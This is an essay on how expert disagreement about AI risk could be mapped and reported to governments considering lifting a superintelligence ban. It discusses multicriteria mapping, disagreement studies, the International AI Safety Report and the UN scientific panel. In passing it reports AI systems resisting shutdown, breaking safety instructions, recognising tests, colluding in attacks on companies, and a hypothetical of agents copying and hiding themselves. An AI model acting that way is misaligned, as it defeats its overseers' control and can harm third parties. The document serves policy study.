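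An option that nobody wants can still affect the results. Suppose the organisers of the ban-or-licence exercise added a third option, lifting the ban unconditionally, and both appraisers scored it 0–40 on avoiding catastrophe and 60–90 on benefits. Neither thinks it better than the licence on any criterion. But its 0 becomes the new bottom of the catastrophe scale, and rescaling shrinks the gap between the ban and the licence on that criterion. If the weights stay the same, the ban's average midpoint rises from 56 to 58 and the licence's from 54 to 63, which puts the licence ahead. Each appraiser still prefers the same option as before, so the change would mislead only someone relying on the average.

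MCM's remedy is to ask the appraisers to reconsider their weights, because the difference between the best and worst scores on catastrophe has grown. If they raised the weight on catastrophe in proportion, the ban would regain its lead. Coburn and colleagues also recommend some helpful precautions. One is an oversight panel with varied interests, although somebody still has to choose the panel. They suggest asking early participants who is missing, and they tell organisers to identify the most obvious option they have excluded.

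Treating participants equally risks false balance. If a map includes nine experts who think a system is dangerous and one who thinks it is safe, each expert gets a chart of the same size. If the organisers invited five from each side to cover the range of opinion, a reader could easily conclude that the field was evenly split. Coburn and colleagues warn that there are nearly always too few participants to count as a statistical sample. A map should therefore appear alongside separate evidence of how many experts hold each view.

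Counting would still not show which views deserve attention. The University of Sussex says that participants must justify their scores and weights by the evidence as they understand it. But under the manual, interviewers must remain neutral and challenge people only to record their reasons clearly. Readers who know the subject can therefore spot a poor argument in the results, but MCM has no stage at which experts examine one another's claims and reject those that fail. Consensus-seeking assessment has such a stage, which is a good reason to use it for the factual questions before mapping what remains. In the ban-or-licence exercise, for example, everyone could start from an agreed account of what existing safety tests have found and then say what they think follows from it.

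Coburn and colleagues accept that a map can inform decisions but is unlikely to prescribe one. An official designing policy can use it to look for options that do reasonably well from every perspective, or for a condition that would make an unpopular option acceptable. If several opponents of the licence wrote in their notes that they would accept it with independent inspections, she could add inspections and ask them to score it again. The map would be much less help to an official who has to certify that a legal condition has been met, because she would have several appraisals and no instructions for turning them into a yes or a no.

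### No known map of superintelligence policy

No multicriteria mapping of superintelligence policy appears to have been published. The University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping* lists more than 20 recommended applications, on subjects from obesity and maize farming to nanotechnology and geoengineering, but none is about AI. The list is selective, so a smaller or less well-known study may exist.

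The geoengineering projects are probably the nearest precedent, since they also concerned technologies that could affect the whole world and that nobody had used at full scale. They compared geoengineering with other ways of tackling climate change. A first study of superintelligence could compare a permanent ban, a ban with a lifting condition, a single supervised international project, licensed private development, and a policy of building only narrower systems. It would need some participants from countries that had no part in drafting the Statement, because a map made only in Britain or the United States could not show how governments elsewhere see the options.

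## What experts disagree about when they disagree about AI risk

Several groups of researchers have studied why experts disagree about the dangers of AI, and the reasons matter for a ban that ends only when scientists agree. Experts who disagree because they lack evidence may agree once somebody collects it, so governments could reasonably wait. Disputes about values or the meaning of "safe" would continue even with that evidence.

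Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, distinguish five kinds of claim that can support an opinion. Disagreements over them call for different remedies, shown here with invented examples:

| Kind of claim | Example | What might settle a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Some present-day models resist shutdown in tests | Collecting data |
| Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive within ten years | Evidence that builds up over time |
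| Causal | Rewarding a model for pleasing people makes it deceptive | Research and experiments |
| Definitional | A system is controllable if people can always switch it off | Agreeing on terms |
| Evaluative | A 1% chance of extinction is too high | Negotiation |

### Arguments on a podcast

Koçak and colleagues looked for these claims in episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast from April 2018 to March 2026. The podcast is a series of long interviews whose guests include many AI researchers and technology executives. Language models summarised what each guest said about AI's effects on society, then listed the guest's conclusions and the claims supporting them. At each step, DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude worked separately, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their answers and made the final decision. The models also added unstated claims that a guest's argument needed. About three-quarters of the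 conclusions depended on at least one unstated claim.

On existential risk, the models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions. Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one and dropped the 40 pairs in which both came from the same speaker, which left 9,182. A pair counted as a conflict only if nobody could consistently hold both conclusions. For example, a person can believe that today's chatbots are harmless and that a superintelligence would be dangerous, so those conclusions would not conflict. By this test, 82% of the pairs conflicted, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for arguments about AI companionship.

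The models then searched each conflicting pair for the specific claims that clashed. They marked a clash as a root if it would remain even after the speakers had settled their other differences. One pair consists of Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can keep a superintelligence under control permanently. Their arguments clash at seven points, but only three are roots:

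- LeCun expects superintelligence to emerge gradually, which would leave time to add safeguards. Yampolskiy expects systems to keep improving and eventually to modify themselves.
- LeCun thinks people could use good AI systems against rogue ones. Yampolskiy replies that an existential disaster allows no second chance.
- LeCun points out that countermeasures have followed earlier technological breakthroughs. Yampolskiy doubts that this history applies to a disaster from which nobody recovers.

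The other four disagreements, including one over whether built-in rules could guarantee obedience, would disappear if the two men settled the first. Both consider human extinction unacceptable.

Across all the conflicting pairs, the average shares of root disagreements were as follows:

| Kind of disagreement | Existential risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% | 38% | 42% |
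| Forecast | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Factual | 19% | 8% | 7% |
| Evaluative | 11% | 7% | 30% |
| Definitional | 4% | under 1% | 10% |

Guests on both sides of the existential-risk debate made many factual claims but seldom disagreed about them. Factual claims made up 39% of the claims in these arguments but only 19% of the root disagreements. Forecasts made up 11% of the claims and 26% of the root disagreements.

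The debate about companionship looks more like a disagreement over values. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, argued that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her results, but he doubted that comfort from an artificial partner was as valuable as comfort from a person. More data on loneliness would not settle that disagreement. However, the contrast between the debates is less certain than it looks in the table. Guests discussing companionship made more value claims to begin with, and the sample was small, so the extra clashes over values could be due to chance.

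The most common pessimistic argument about existential risk, which 12 guests made, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would displace humanity. The most common optimistic argument, which 10 made, was that current research offers no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. One person could believe both. Someone deciding whether to lift a ban needs to know whether a superintelligence would be safe if built, and an expert's forecast that it is fifty years away does not answer that question. Some of the disagreement over forecasts is therefore irrelevant to the lifting condition.

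### How far to trust the percentages

Fridman chose the guests, who are not a scientific panel. One of the existential-risk pairs is between the film director Alex Garland and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. The sample is also smaller than the number of pairs suggests, since all 9,182 come from 193 conclusions. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the conclusions instead of the pairs, and the excess of causal and forecast disagreements remained.

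The sorting of disagreements by type depends on the models' judgement. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found about 74% of the clashes that GPT-4.1 accepted in the end, and they agreed on the type of about 85% of those. Two doctoral students checked the extraction of 200 arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check how the models classified disagreements. The labels can also mislead. The models called the dispute between LeCun and Yampolskiy over countermeasures factual, although the two could accept the same history and still disagree about whether it is a guide to the future.

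People often leave their values unstated. Across all the interviews, the models had to supply 42.5% of the evaluative claims, compared with about 9% of the factual ones. Koçak and colleagues argue that their method therefore catches hidden conflicts over values. But it can recover only the values that a speaker's argument needs. A guest asked whether AI could wipe out humanity, for example, can answer without saying how much risk would be worth taking for a cure for cancer.

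That question would be hard to avoid in deciding whether to lift a ban. Similarly, in the interviews about jobs, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI will eliminate jobs but disagreed about whether the change is desirable and whether governments should treat it as urgent. Two of their four root disagreements were about values. The 11% share for existential risk therefore probably understates how much experts would disagree over values if asked what to do.

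Koçak and colleagues also acknowledge that their scheme does not separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what counts as good evidence. When the models gave a dispute about evidence a label outside the five types, the researchers recoded it as evaluative. One such dispute, between the chemist Lee Cronin and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, was over whether anyone can validly assign probabilities to these risks. Experts who disagree about that do not share the standards of evidence that Miller requires for a consensus based on knowledge, and an experiment cannot persuade someone who rejects its method.

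### Two sets of beliefs about control

Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Their beliefs tended to form two clusters. Respondents who expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own were more likely to think that people can always switch off a misbehaving system and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Others expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought AI researchers should worry about catastrophe.

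These clusters are tendencies rather than opposing camps. Field found that 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These figures total 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Someone can hold both views by believing the danger is real but campaigners exaggerate it.

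Many respondents did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that an agent with almost any goal would have reasons to keep itself running, because it cannot achieve the goal once switched off. Of those surveyed, 63% had at most heard of the term. People who knew more of the vocabulary were generally more worried, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, better teaching might bring experts' views closer together.

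The data give this explanation only weak support. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that opinion (0.23 squared). People who already worry about AI may also be more likely to read about its dangers. 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced systems, so many must have come across the idea or worked it out without knowing its name.

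Field also tested whether reading changed respondents' opinions. Each respondent read a short passage, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the passages were not statistically significant. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because a few minutes' reading teaches much less than studying a subject. The sample is also a problem, since only about 10% of those invited replied and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

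### Rival conceptions of intelligence

Whether someone sees AI as a tool or an agent may depend on what they think intelligence is. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes a spectrum between two views. Realists regard intelligence as a single capacity that all intelligent systems have to some degree. Pluralists regard it as different abilities, each tied to a particular body and environment, with no common scale for ranking them.

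A definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter expresses the realist view in mathematical form. They measure the intelligence *Υ* of an agent *π* by adding up its performance in every possible environment:

*Υ(π)* = Σμ *wμ* × *Vμ(π)*

*Vμ(π)* is how well the agent does in environment *μ*, and *wμ* is the weight given to that environment. Suppose system A scores 90 at writing software and 10 at navigating a forest, while system B scores 30 and 60. With equal weights, A leads 50 to 45. If navigation gets 60% of the weight, B leads 48 to 42. Realists think some choice of weights is right, or at least better than others, while pluralists think the weighted sum has no meaning.

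The Statement on Superintelligence partly avoids this dispute. A system that outperformed humans at every task would rank above them however the tasks were weighted, so a pluralist can understand what the signatories want to ban. But a pluralist may still doubt that "all cognitive tasks" refers to a definite list, or that better test scores bring such a system any closer.

The two views lead researchers to interpret the same results differently. In 2023 a group at Microsoft described GPT-4 as an early version of artificial general intelligence because it did well in so many fields. Pluralists attribute that breadth to statistical patterns in an enormous amount of text. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, writing before GPT-4 existed, criticised this kind of reasoning by repeating an older joke that compares it to claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a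 moon landing.

Oldenburg and colleagues think that naming these assumptions will help researchers separate disputes they can settle with data from disputes that need philosophical argument. Some disputes need both. Realists have pointed to abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow, and pluralists have answered that the suddenness comes from how researchers score the tests. Suppose a model must produce a five-digit answer and earns a point only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of fully correct answers rises from about 3% to 17% to 59%, so steady progress looks like a sudden jump. Anyone can check this by scoring the same answers digit by digit, but the result will not show whether the model "does arithmetic" in the human sense.

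Each conception also has its own model of risk. Realists tend to fear a single system that surpasses people at everything and pursues its own goals, so they look for safety methods that would work in any setting and favour laws based on a system's capabilities. Pluralists tend to worry about separate harms in separate settings, such as biased sentencing, lost jobs and misinformation, and prefer rules for each use. A panel of realists and pluralists might agree on every test result and still disagree about which dangers to assess, which is what Stirling calls ambiguity.

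However, people's conceptions of intelligence are only loosely connected to the risks they worry about. Oldenburg and colleagues infer people's assumptions from published work and do not measure how common each view is. They accept that many researchers fall between the two conceptions or worry about both kinds of harm. A pluralist could also fear extinction, because a system without general intelligence might still be catastrophic if it were highly skilled at hacking, persuasion and biology.

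Koçak and colleagues found that only 4% of root disagreements about existential risk were definitional, which seems to count against the idea that differing conceptions of intelligence divide the field. But their models could detect a clash only between claims that the arguments contained or depended on. If a guest's idea of intelligence led her to expect rapid progress, the models would probably have recorded her forecast but not the idea behind it.

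### Forecasters who tried to settle their differences

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports on a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people with opposing views to find out what would change their minds. The "concerned" group, made up of specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The "skeptical" group, made up mainly of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions), put it at 0.12%.

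Over several months, the participants explained their reasoning to each other and looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants estimated that the answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow the gap of twenty percentage points by only about one point.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, shows why the gap is hard to close. A probability of 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832, and 20% means odds of 1 to 4. To move from the first to the second, a sceptic would need evidence about 208 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. A concerned expert would need equally strong evidence in the other direction to reach the sceptics' figure. A model that resists shutdown in a test is unlikely to be evidence that strong, because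 a sceptic would expect some models to misbehave even in a world that avoided catastrophe.

The groups were much closer when they considered a longer period and a broader set of harms. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* also noted that some sceptics took the long-term danger seriously. Much of the disagreement was therefore about when disaster might come and how complete it would be. A body assessing whether superintelligence is safe could find deep division or near agreement, depending on which period it chose to ask about.

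Koçak and colleagues cite this project as independent support for their finding that causal beliefs and forecasts, not moral conflict, drive the debate. It does provide some support, but both studies focused on how likely a catastrophe is, and people can disagree widely about that while sharing the same values.

Past accuracy does not show whether to believe superforecasters or risk specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people, including superforecasters and specialists in risks such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The institute also runs panels of experts and skilled forecasters who predict AI progress, according to its *About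 FRI*. Asking a panel the same questions about risk every year would show whether the groups were converging as evidence accumulated.

### European experts on policy

Experts can also agree on what they want but doubt that they will get it. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) asked 29 specialists about the future of AI governance in Europe. They used a policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that aims to bring out the range of opinion, whereas an ordinary Delphi steers experts towards agreement. The participants, who answered in mid-2024, were mostly academics, think-tank and NGO staff, and European Union officials.

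Of those who answered, 86% thought it desirable to have strong instruments of global AI governance by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought it likely. 81% expected AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up, which 86% considered undesirable. Participants widely agreed that the EU should stop relying on industry to regulate itself. They were more divided on whether the EU should regulate chips and computing power, and on whether international cooperation should focus on the most advanced systems. Several said they were more concerned about harms to society in the near and medium term than about extinction.

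Pessimism about enforcement could keep the ban in place, because the 2025 Statement's condition for lifting it is that superintelligence "will be done" safely. Laboratory tests would not reassure an expert who held this view. She would need to see governments and companies behave differently.

The agreement over goals may partly reflect who took part. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one answered the second, and Ojanen and colleagues suggest that the panel's composition may explain why it did not see regulation as a threat to innovation. Their measure of consensus also needs to be read with caution because it combines neighbouring answers. When asked whether governments would severely restrict larger AI models for safety reasons, 41% answered "unlikely" and another 41% were neutral. Ojanen and colleagues count this as a high level of consensus, although half of those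 respondents leaned neither way. An official who counted neutral scientists in the same way could announce a broad consensus on superintelligence that did not exist.

### Waiting for evidence or recording disagreement now

This research gives defenders of consensus some encouragement. About two-thirds of the root disagreements over existential risk in the podcast study were about causal claims or forecasts, and research can narrow some of them. Engineers could build rules into a series of increasingly capable models and measure whether the rules keep working. They could also stage contests between AI systems to see whether well-behaved ones can stop rogue ones. If experts' views converged as results came in, a map of their disagreements drawn today might give official standing to positions that some experts would otherwise have dropped.

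Nobody can fully test some of the most important claims without building a superintelligence. LeCun believes that good AI systems could restrain a rogue one. A small trial could support him, but a trial with a superintelligence might cause a catastrophe if he is wrong. Yampolskiy believes that permanent control is impossible, and no trial of limited length could show that control will last forever. Under a ban, developers could not legally run either trial at full scale.

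Tests on weaker systems are also better at revealing danger than at establishing safety. If safeguards repeatedly fail on models less capable than people, most experts will probably doubt that the same safeguards would hold a superintelligence. If the safeguards work, a pessimist can reply that a more capable system would find a way around them. Evidence could therefore unite experts against lifting the ban more easily than in favour of it. This might change with a new kind of design whose safety did not depend on how capable the system was. However, Yampolskiy argues that formal verification (mathematical proof that software behaves as specified) can never give complete certainty about a system that modifies itself.

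This is a good reason to record the disagreement now, even for people who hope to reach a consensus later. Before the next round of experiments, researchers could ask each expert which results would change their estimate and by how much, as the Forecasting Research Institute did. Experts who had answered in writing would find it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. If many of them could not name any result, short of a working superintelligence, that would change their estimate, ministers would know that further research was unlikely to satisfy the lifting condition.

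## How international AI assessments report disagreement

Two international bodies already review the evidence on AI for governments, and both have instructions to record disagreement as well as consensus. One produces the International AI Safety Report, and the other is a United Nations scientific panel that published its first findings in July 2026. Neither has power over a ban on superintelligence, but officials looking for scientific agreement would probably turn to them first.

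### The International AI Safety Report

The governments that met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which had editions in 2025 and February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, who also signed the Statement on Superintelligence, chairs it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) credits more than 100 experts. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated one member of an advisory panel. The experts had "full discretion" over the content, so governments do not approve the text line by line the way they approve the IPCC's summaries.

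Authors aim for consensus but do not have to reach it. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety Principles and Procedures*, which sets the rules for the early editions, requires them to state clearly where experts agree and to acknowledge "where and why there is disagreement in the wider expert community". If the contributors cannot agree, the report can note dissenting views, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*.

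The word "why" matters because an official who reads only that experts disagree about losing control of AI can do little except wait. If she also reads that one group expects progress to slow down and another expects AI to speed up AI research, she knows which evidence to look for. The rules also separate disputes among the authors from disputes in the field. A text that all the authors accept can still report disagreement, because they can agree on an accurate description of a dispute between other experts.

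Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the 2026 Safety Report on several central points. These include the description of alignment problems, in which AI's behavior departs from human goals. The panel counts loss of control among these problems. Any agreement between the two assessments about loss of control is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two unconnected teams would be.

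### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. The Secretary-General chose them from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. They come from 37 countries, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, and serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Four work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Its author, Tony Oweke, had represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI.

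The panel has to report every year on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. Its mandate is to document scientific "consensus and disagreements" without recommending policies. Governments discuss policy at a separate new forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) first met in March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Journalist Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the panel with Bengio, said the members wrote it in about a month and a half. The panel warns that AI's capabilities are advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern them, and that a few companies and countries dominate its development. It also concludes that nobody has a reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

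### How many members had to agree

The National reported Ressa as saying that the panel required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding. She described a stricter standard in the United Nations transcript of the launch, where she called the contents "the minimum we all agree on".

The report's disclaimer is looser, claiming a "broad consensus" without expecting any member to endorse every point. It also describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous". Bengio described a third standard when he briefed the General Assembly in June, saying that seeking consensus sometimes meant keeping to matters on which "a sufficient majority" agreed. A claim accepted by 30 of the 40 members might meet Bengio's standard but would not meet Ressa's, and the disclaimer does not resolve the difference.

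The panel does not appear to have published formal rules on dissent. Oweke notes that the resolution creating the panel did not say how the panel should set its rules of procedure, because governments could not agree on detailed principles. The FAQ explains how members disclose conflicts of interest but not what happens when they disagree.

The fullest account is Bengio's answer to the European Union's delegate, recorded in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary* (2026). At a meeting in Madrid in April, the members considered what would happen if one person's strong objection to a statement held up the whole report. They agreed that everyone would read the finished text and either accept or reject it. If anyone rejected it, the majority could still publish the report, which would disclose the rejection at the end, but nobody did.

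This procedure sensibly prevents a single member from blocking the report, but each member makes only one decision, on the whole document. A member who argued unsuccessfully for a stronger warning would have little reason to reject a report she otherwise supported. The lack of recorded dissent therefore shows only that all 40 members found the report acceptable as a whole.

### Disagreement in the preliminary report

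The panel reports disagreement about economic forecasts fairly well. It contrasts estimates that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years with others that it will raise GDP by 5% to 7%. It also describes a scenario in which machines do nearly all work, output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. The panel traces the differences to assumptions about how widely firms will adopt AI and whether new kinds of work will appear. It adds that most of the disagreement in one large forecasting exercise remained when participants assumed the same rate of AI progress.

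Bengio offered a different explanation at the launch, saying that economists typically reach different conclusions because they disagree about where AI will be in a few years. If he is right, governments should study AI's capabilities, but if the forecasting exercise is a better guide, they should study how employers and workers respond to those capabilities.

The panel does not always give experts' reasons for disagreeing. On elections, it writes that some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference and that others contest this. It gives some facts about the cases but neither group's argument.

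The panel also presents a narrower range of futures for AI progress than its co-chair does. Bengio told reporters that capabilities might level off, which would let poorer countries catch up, or keep growing exponentially, which would probably widen the gap. The report's list of possible trajectories follows one path through short-, medium- and long-term stages, ending with AI agents that improve themselves. It mentions that shortages of energy and data hamper progress, but does not describe a future in which progress stops.

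### Whether the rule excludes early warnings

The panel warns that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because they need evidence before making important decisions about AI, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late". The panel's rule for including findings could make this problem worse. Ressa explained that the most contested findings needed "the most evidence and the most negotiation". New dangers are often contested because few people have studied them, so the rule requires the most evidence for findings that are likely to have the least.

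Suppose two laboratories find that AI agents can copy themselves to outside computers and hide there. Thirty members of the panel find the experiments convincing, and ten want someone to repeat them first. If the panel reports only what all its members accept, governments will not read about the danger until the ten are satisfied.

The wait could be long, because the figures in the first report run to May 2026 and the next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow three- to eightfold in a year. The panel can issue shorter briefs between annual reports, and Oweke notes that these receive less scientific scrutiny. The briefs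 would suit early warnings if the panel does not apply the same rule to them.

Despite the rule, the report includes some early warnings to governments. According to the report, AI systems have broken safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down, and some can recognise when they are being tested. It also lists collusion between AI agents as a risk. Later that summer, OpenAI's agents worked together in the attacks on real companies.

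Warnings are more likely to survive in a weaker form. Members who disagree about how probable a disaster is can still agree that nobody can rule it out. Ressa twice described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". But a government deciding how much to spend on precautions also needs some idea of how serious the risk could be. Engineers planning sea walls had the same need when the IPCC left out rapid ice loss.

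### The case for caution

The panel's report went to all 193 UN member states, many of which distrust one another. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls global technical consensus "a necessary prerequisite" for any worldwide commitment to protect people from AI. The panel may already have gained some authority from such consensus. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the report's main value is how quickly experts from different countries agreed on core issues.

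Panel members could also expect governments to look for weaknesses. At the June briefing, India's delegate insisted that they keep strictly to their mandate and give as much attention to AI's benefits for developing countries as to its risks. If the panel had published a warning that only 25 members supported, a government that disliked it could have pointed to the other 15.

Oweke describes a tension between political legitimacy and scientific credibility. Governments are more likely to trust a body that responds to their priorities, but scientists must be free to report unwelcome evidence. Bengio's answer is to keep evidence and preferences apart, because "when they mix, the truth gets distorted". He cites the political bargaining over the IPCC's summary as an example.

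These are good reasons for a high standard before the panel presents a claim as established, but weaker reasons for leaving a dispute out, because the panel can describe a dispute without taking a side. In the example of the self-copying agents, all 40 members could have agreed to state that two laboratories had reported the behaviour, that most of the panel found the experiments convincing, and that some wanted them repeated. That statement would have given governments the warning without overstating the panel's agreement.

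### The case against smoothing

The sharpest published criticism comes from Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), they object that the panel has a mandate to document disagreement but has presented "a smoothed broad consensus". They expect 40 experts from different disciplines and regions to disagree, and believe that much of such a panel's value lies in showing which questions are contested. Dignum is not opposed to the panel itself, having served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating it.

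They want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and explain how it treats minority positions. They also want it to present competing views, with the basis for each, where members disagree, and to use standard terms for the strength of the evidence. The descriptions of the threshold from Ressa, Bengio and the disclaimer conflict, which supports the request to publish it.

Tucker and colleagues also complain that the panel gives more attention to the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems. This seems overstated, since the report discusses child abuse images, surveillance and neglected languages at some length. But their complaint exposes a problem with Ressa's image of a floor, which is accurate only if everyone who disagreed with the text wanted a more alarming one. Some experts might have wanted less about catastrophe, and a reader cannot tell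 how many panel members held either view.

Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a separate advisory council that would try to approve each annual report by consensus and need a two-thirds majority if that failed. Council members could record their dissent in footnotes, which would have made it easier to see exactly which claims they rejected than a vote on the whole document would. But the council could also have changed the experts' wording by a two-thirds vote, which might have brought back the political bargaining that Bengio wanted to avoid.

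### Loss of control as a plural finding

The panel's finding on loss of control shows what a consensus text can leave out. The panel warns that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI agents more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot manage it adequately. It does not estimate how likely loss of control is or when it might happen, and it presents no rival views. Loss of control is also missing from its seven examples of subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. One source it cites for the lack of reliable control methods is a paper from 2015, which cannot show whether researchers have developed any since.

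A plural and conditional version could keep the part that everyone accepts. It might begin by stating that nobody can guarantee that a highly autonomous system will follow instructions, and that some systems have disobeyed safety instructions in laboratory tests. Three invented positions could follow:

| Position | Main assumptions | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People could lose control of advanced agents within a few years | Progress continues at its recent rate, AI speeds up AI research, and misbehaviour in tests carries over to real use | Progress on long tasks stalls, or independent testers learn to detect deception reliably |
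| The danger is real, but engineers can prevent it in time | Capabilities grow gradually, weaker systems reveal problems first, and companies fix them | Agents repeatedly evade safeguards that passed independent tests, or a new model has dangerous abilities that nobody expected |
| Present tests are a poor guide to whether people will lose control | Agents misbehave mainly because of how researchers design the tests, and they remain unreliable on long tasks | Agents resist shutdown in ordinary use, or complete projects lasting weeks without help |

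The second position resembles LeCun's view that superintelligence would emerge slowly enough for people to add safeguards. The positions partly rest on different readings of the same results. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a set of AI research tasks on which agents beat human researchers when the work took up to two hours, but succeeded less often when it took eight. Someone who holds the first position would expect newer models to close that gap, and the panel notes that capabilities have improved since. Someone who holds the third would see a lasting weakness. Further tests on longer tasks could show which of the two is closer to the truth, without anyone building a superintelligence.

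This version would also help governments compare policies, though the panel could not recommend one. Independent testing of AI agents would be useful under all three positions, because it could reveal a danger, check a safeguard or show that a fear was exaggerated. Halting development of more capable agents would be much easier to justify under the first position than the third.

To avoid suggesting three equal camps, the panel could ask its members which position is closest to their own and publish the totals without names. The UN chose the 40 members partly for balance between regions and disciplines, so the totals could not replace a survey of the field. A company could still quote the third row alone to argue that there is nothing to worry about. The opening statement would make that harder, because even the members who chose the third row would have agreed that nobody can guarantee control.

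## Whether lifting a ban requires a single verdict

A government that received several expert positions on loss of control would still have to either keep the ban or lift it. It could not partly lift the ban to match the share of its advisers who thought superintelligence was safe. To decide, it needs only an agreed way of getting from the scientists' answers to a decision, however many answers there are. Both sides in the dispute over consensus sometimes write as if scientists also had to give it a single yes-or-no answer.

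### Decision, finding and rule

Suppose a town council has to limit how many people may stand on an old footbridge. Five engineers estimate that it can hold 80, 100, 100, 120 and 200 people. The council could arrive at a single limit either by asking the engineers to agree on one figure or by keeping all five estimates and applying a rule it had adopted beforehand, such as using the lowest.

A ban on superintelligence involves the same parts. The decision, which politicians make, is whether to keep the ban or lift it. The expert finding is what scientists report about the danger, whether in one agreed statement or in forty separate appraisals. The decision rule, fixed in advance, turns those appraisals into a decision. The lifting condition's phrase "broad scientific consensus" could describe a finding, if scientists have agreed on a statement, or the result of a rule, if enough scientists,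 judging separately, thought the danger low enough. The condition also leaves politicians some discretion, because it asks that the ban not end before scientists agree but doesn't require it to end once they do.

The STS critics object to committees pushing experts into one finding, but not to governments then making a decision. Stirling wants politicians to answer for their decisions instead of presenting them as dictated by science, a habit he links to "blame management". He also wants experts to show which option follows from each decision rule, such as the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. His working model is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which publishes its members' contrasting recommendations and the reasons for them.

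### Nine votes and one interest rate

The committee's nine members set the Bank's main interest rate by majority vote. The minutes in the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026) record a 5–4 vote in February 2026 to keep it at 3.75%. The four in the minority wanted a cut to 3.5%. The Business Times' *Bank of England holds rates after narrow 5-4 vote, signals reduction ahead* (2026) describes three groups on the committee. Three members of the majority accepted that inflation was weakening but wanted to keep rates high for longer in case it settled above the target. The other two, one of them Governor Andrew Bailey, thought the evidence for a cut was growing but not yet sufficient. The minority worried more that a weak economy would push inflation too low.

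Banks and borrowers knew the interest rate that afternoon without anyone having to negotiate a common account of the economy. They could also see from the published reasons what might change it. Bailey, for example, said his position would probably shift if a forecast fall in inflation looked likely to last.

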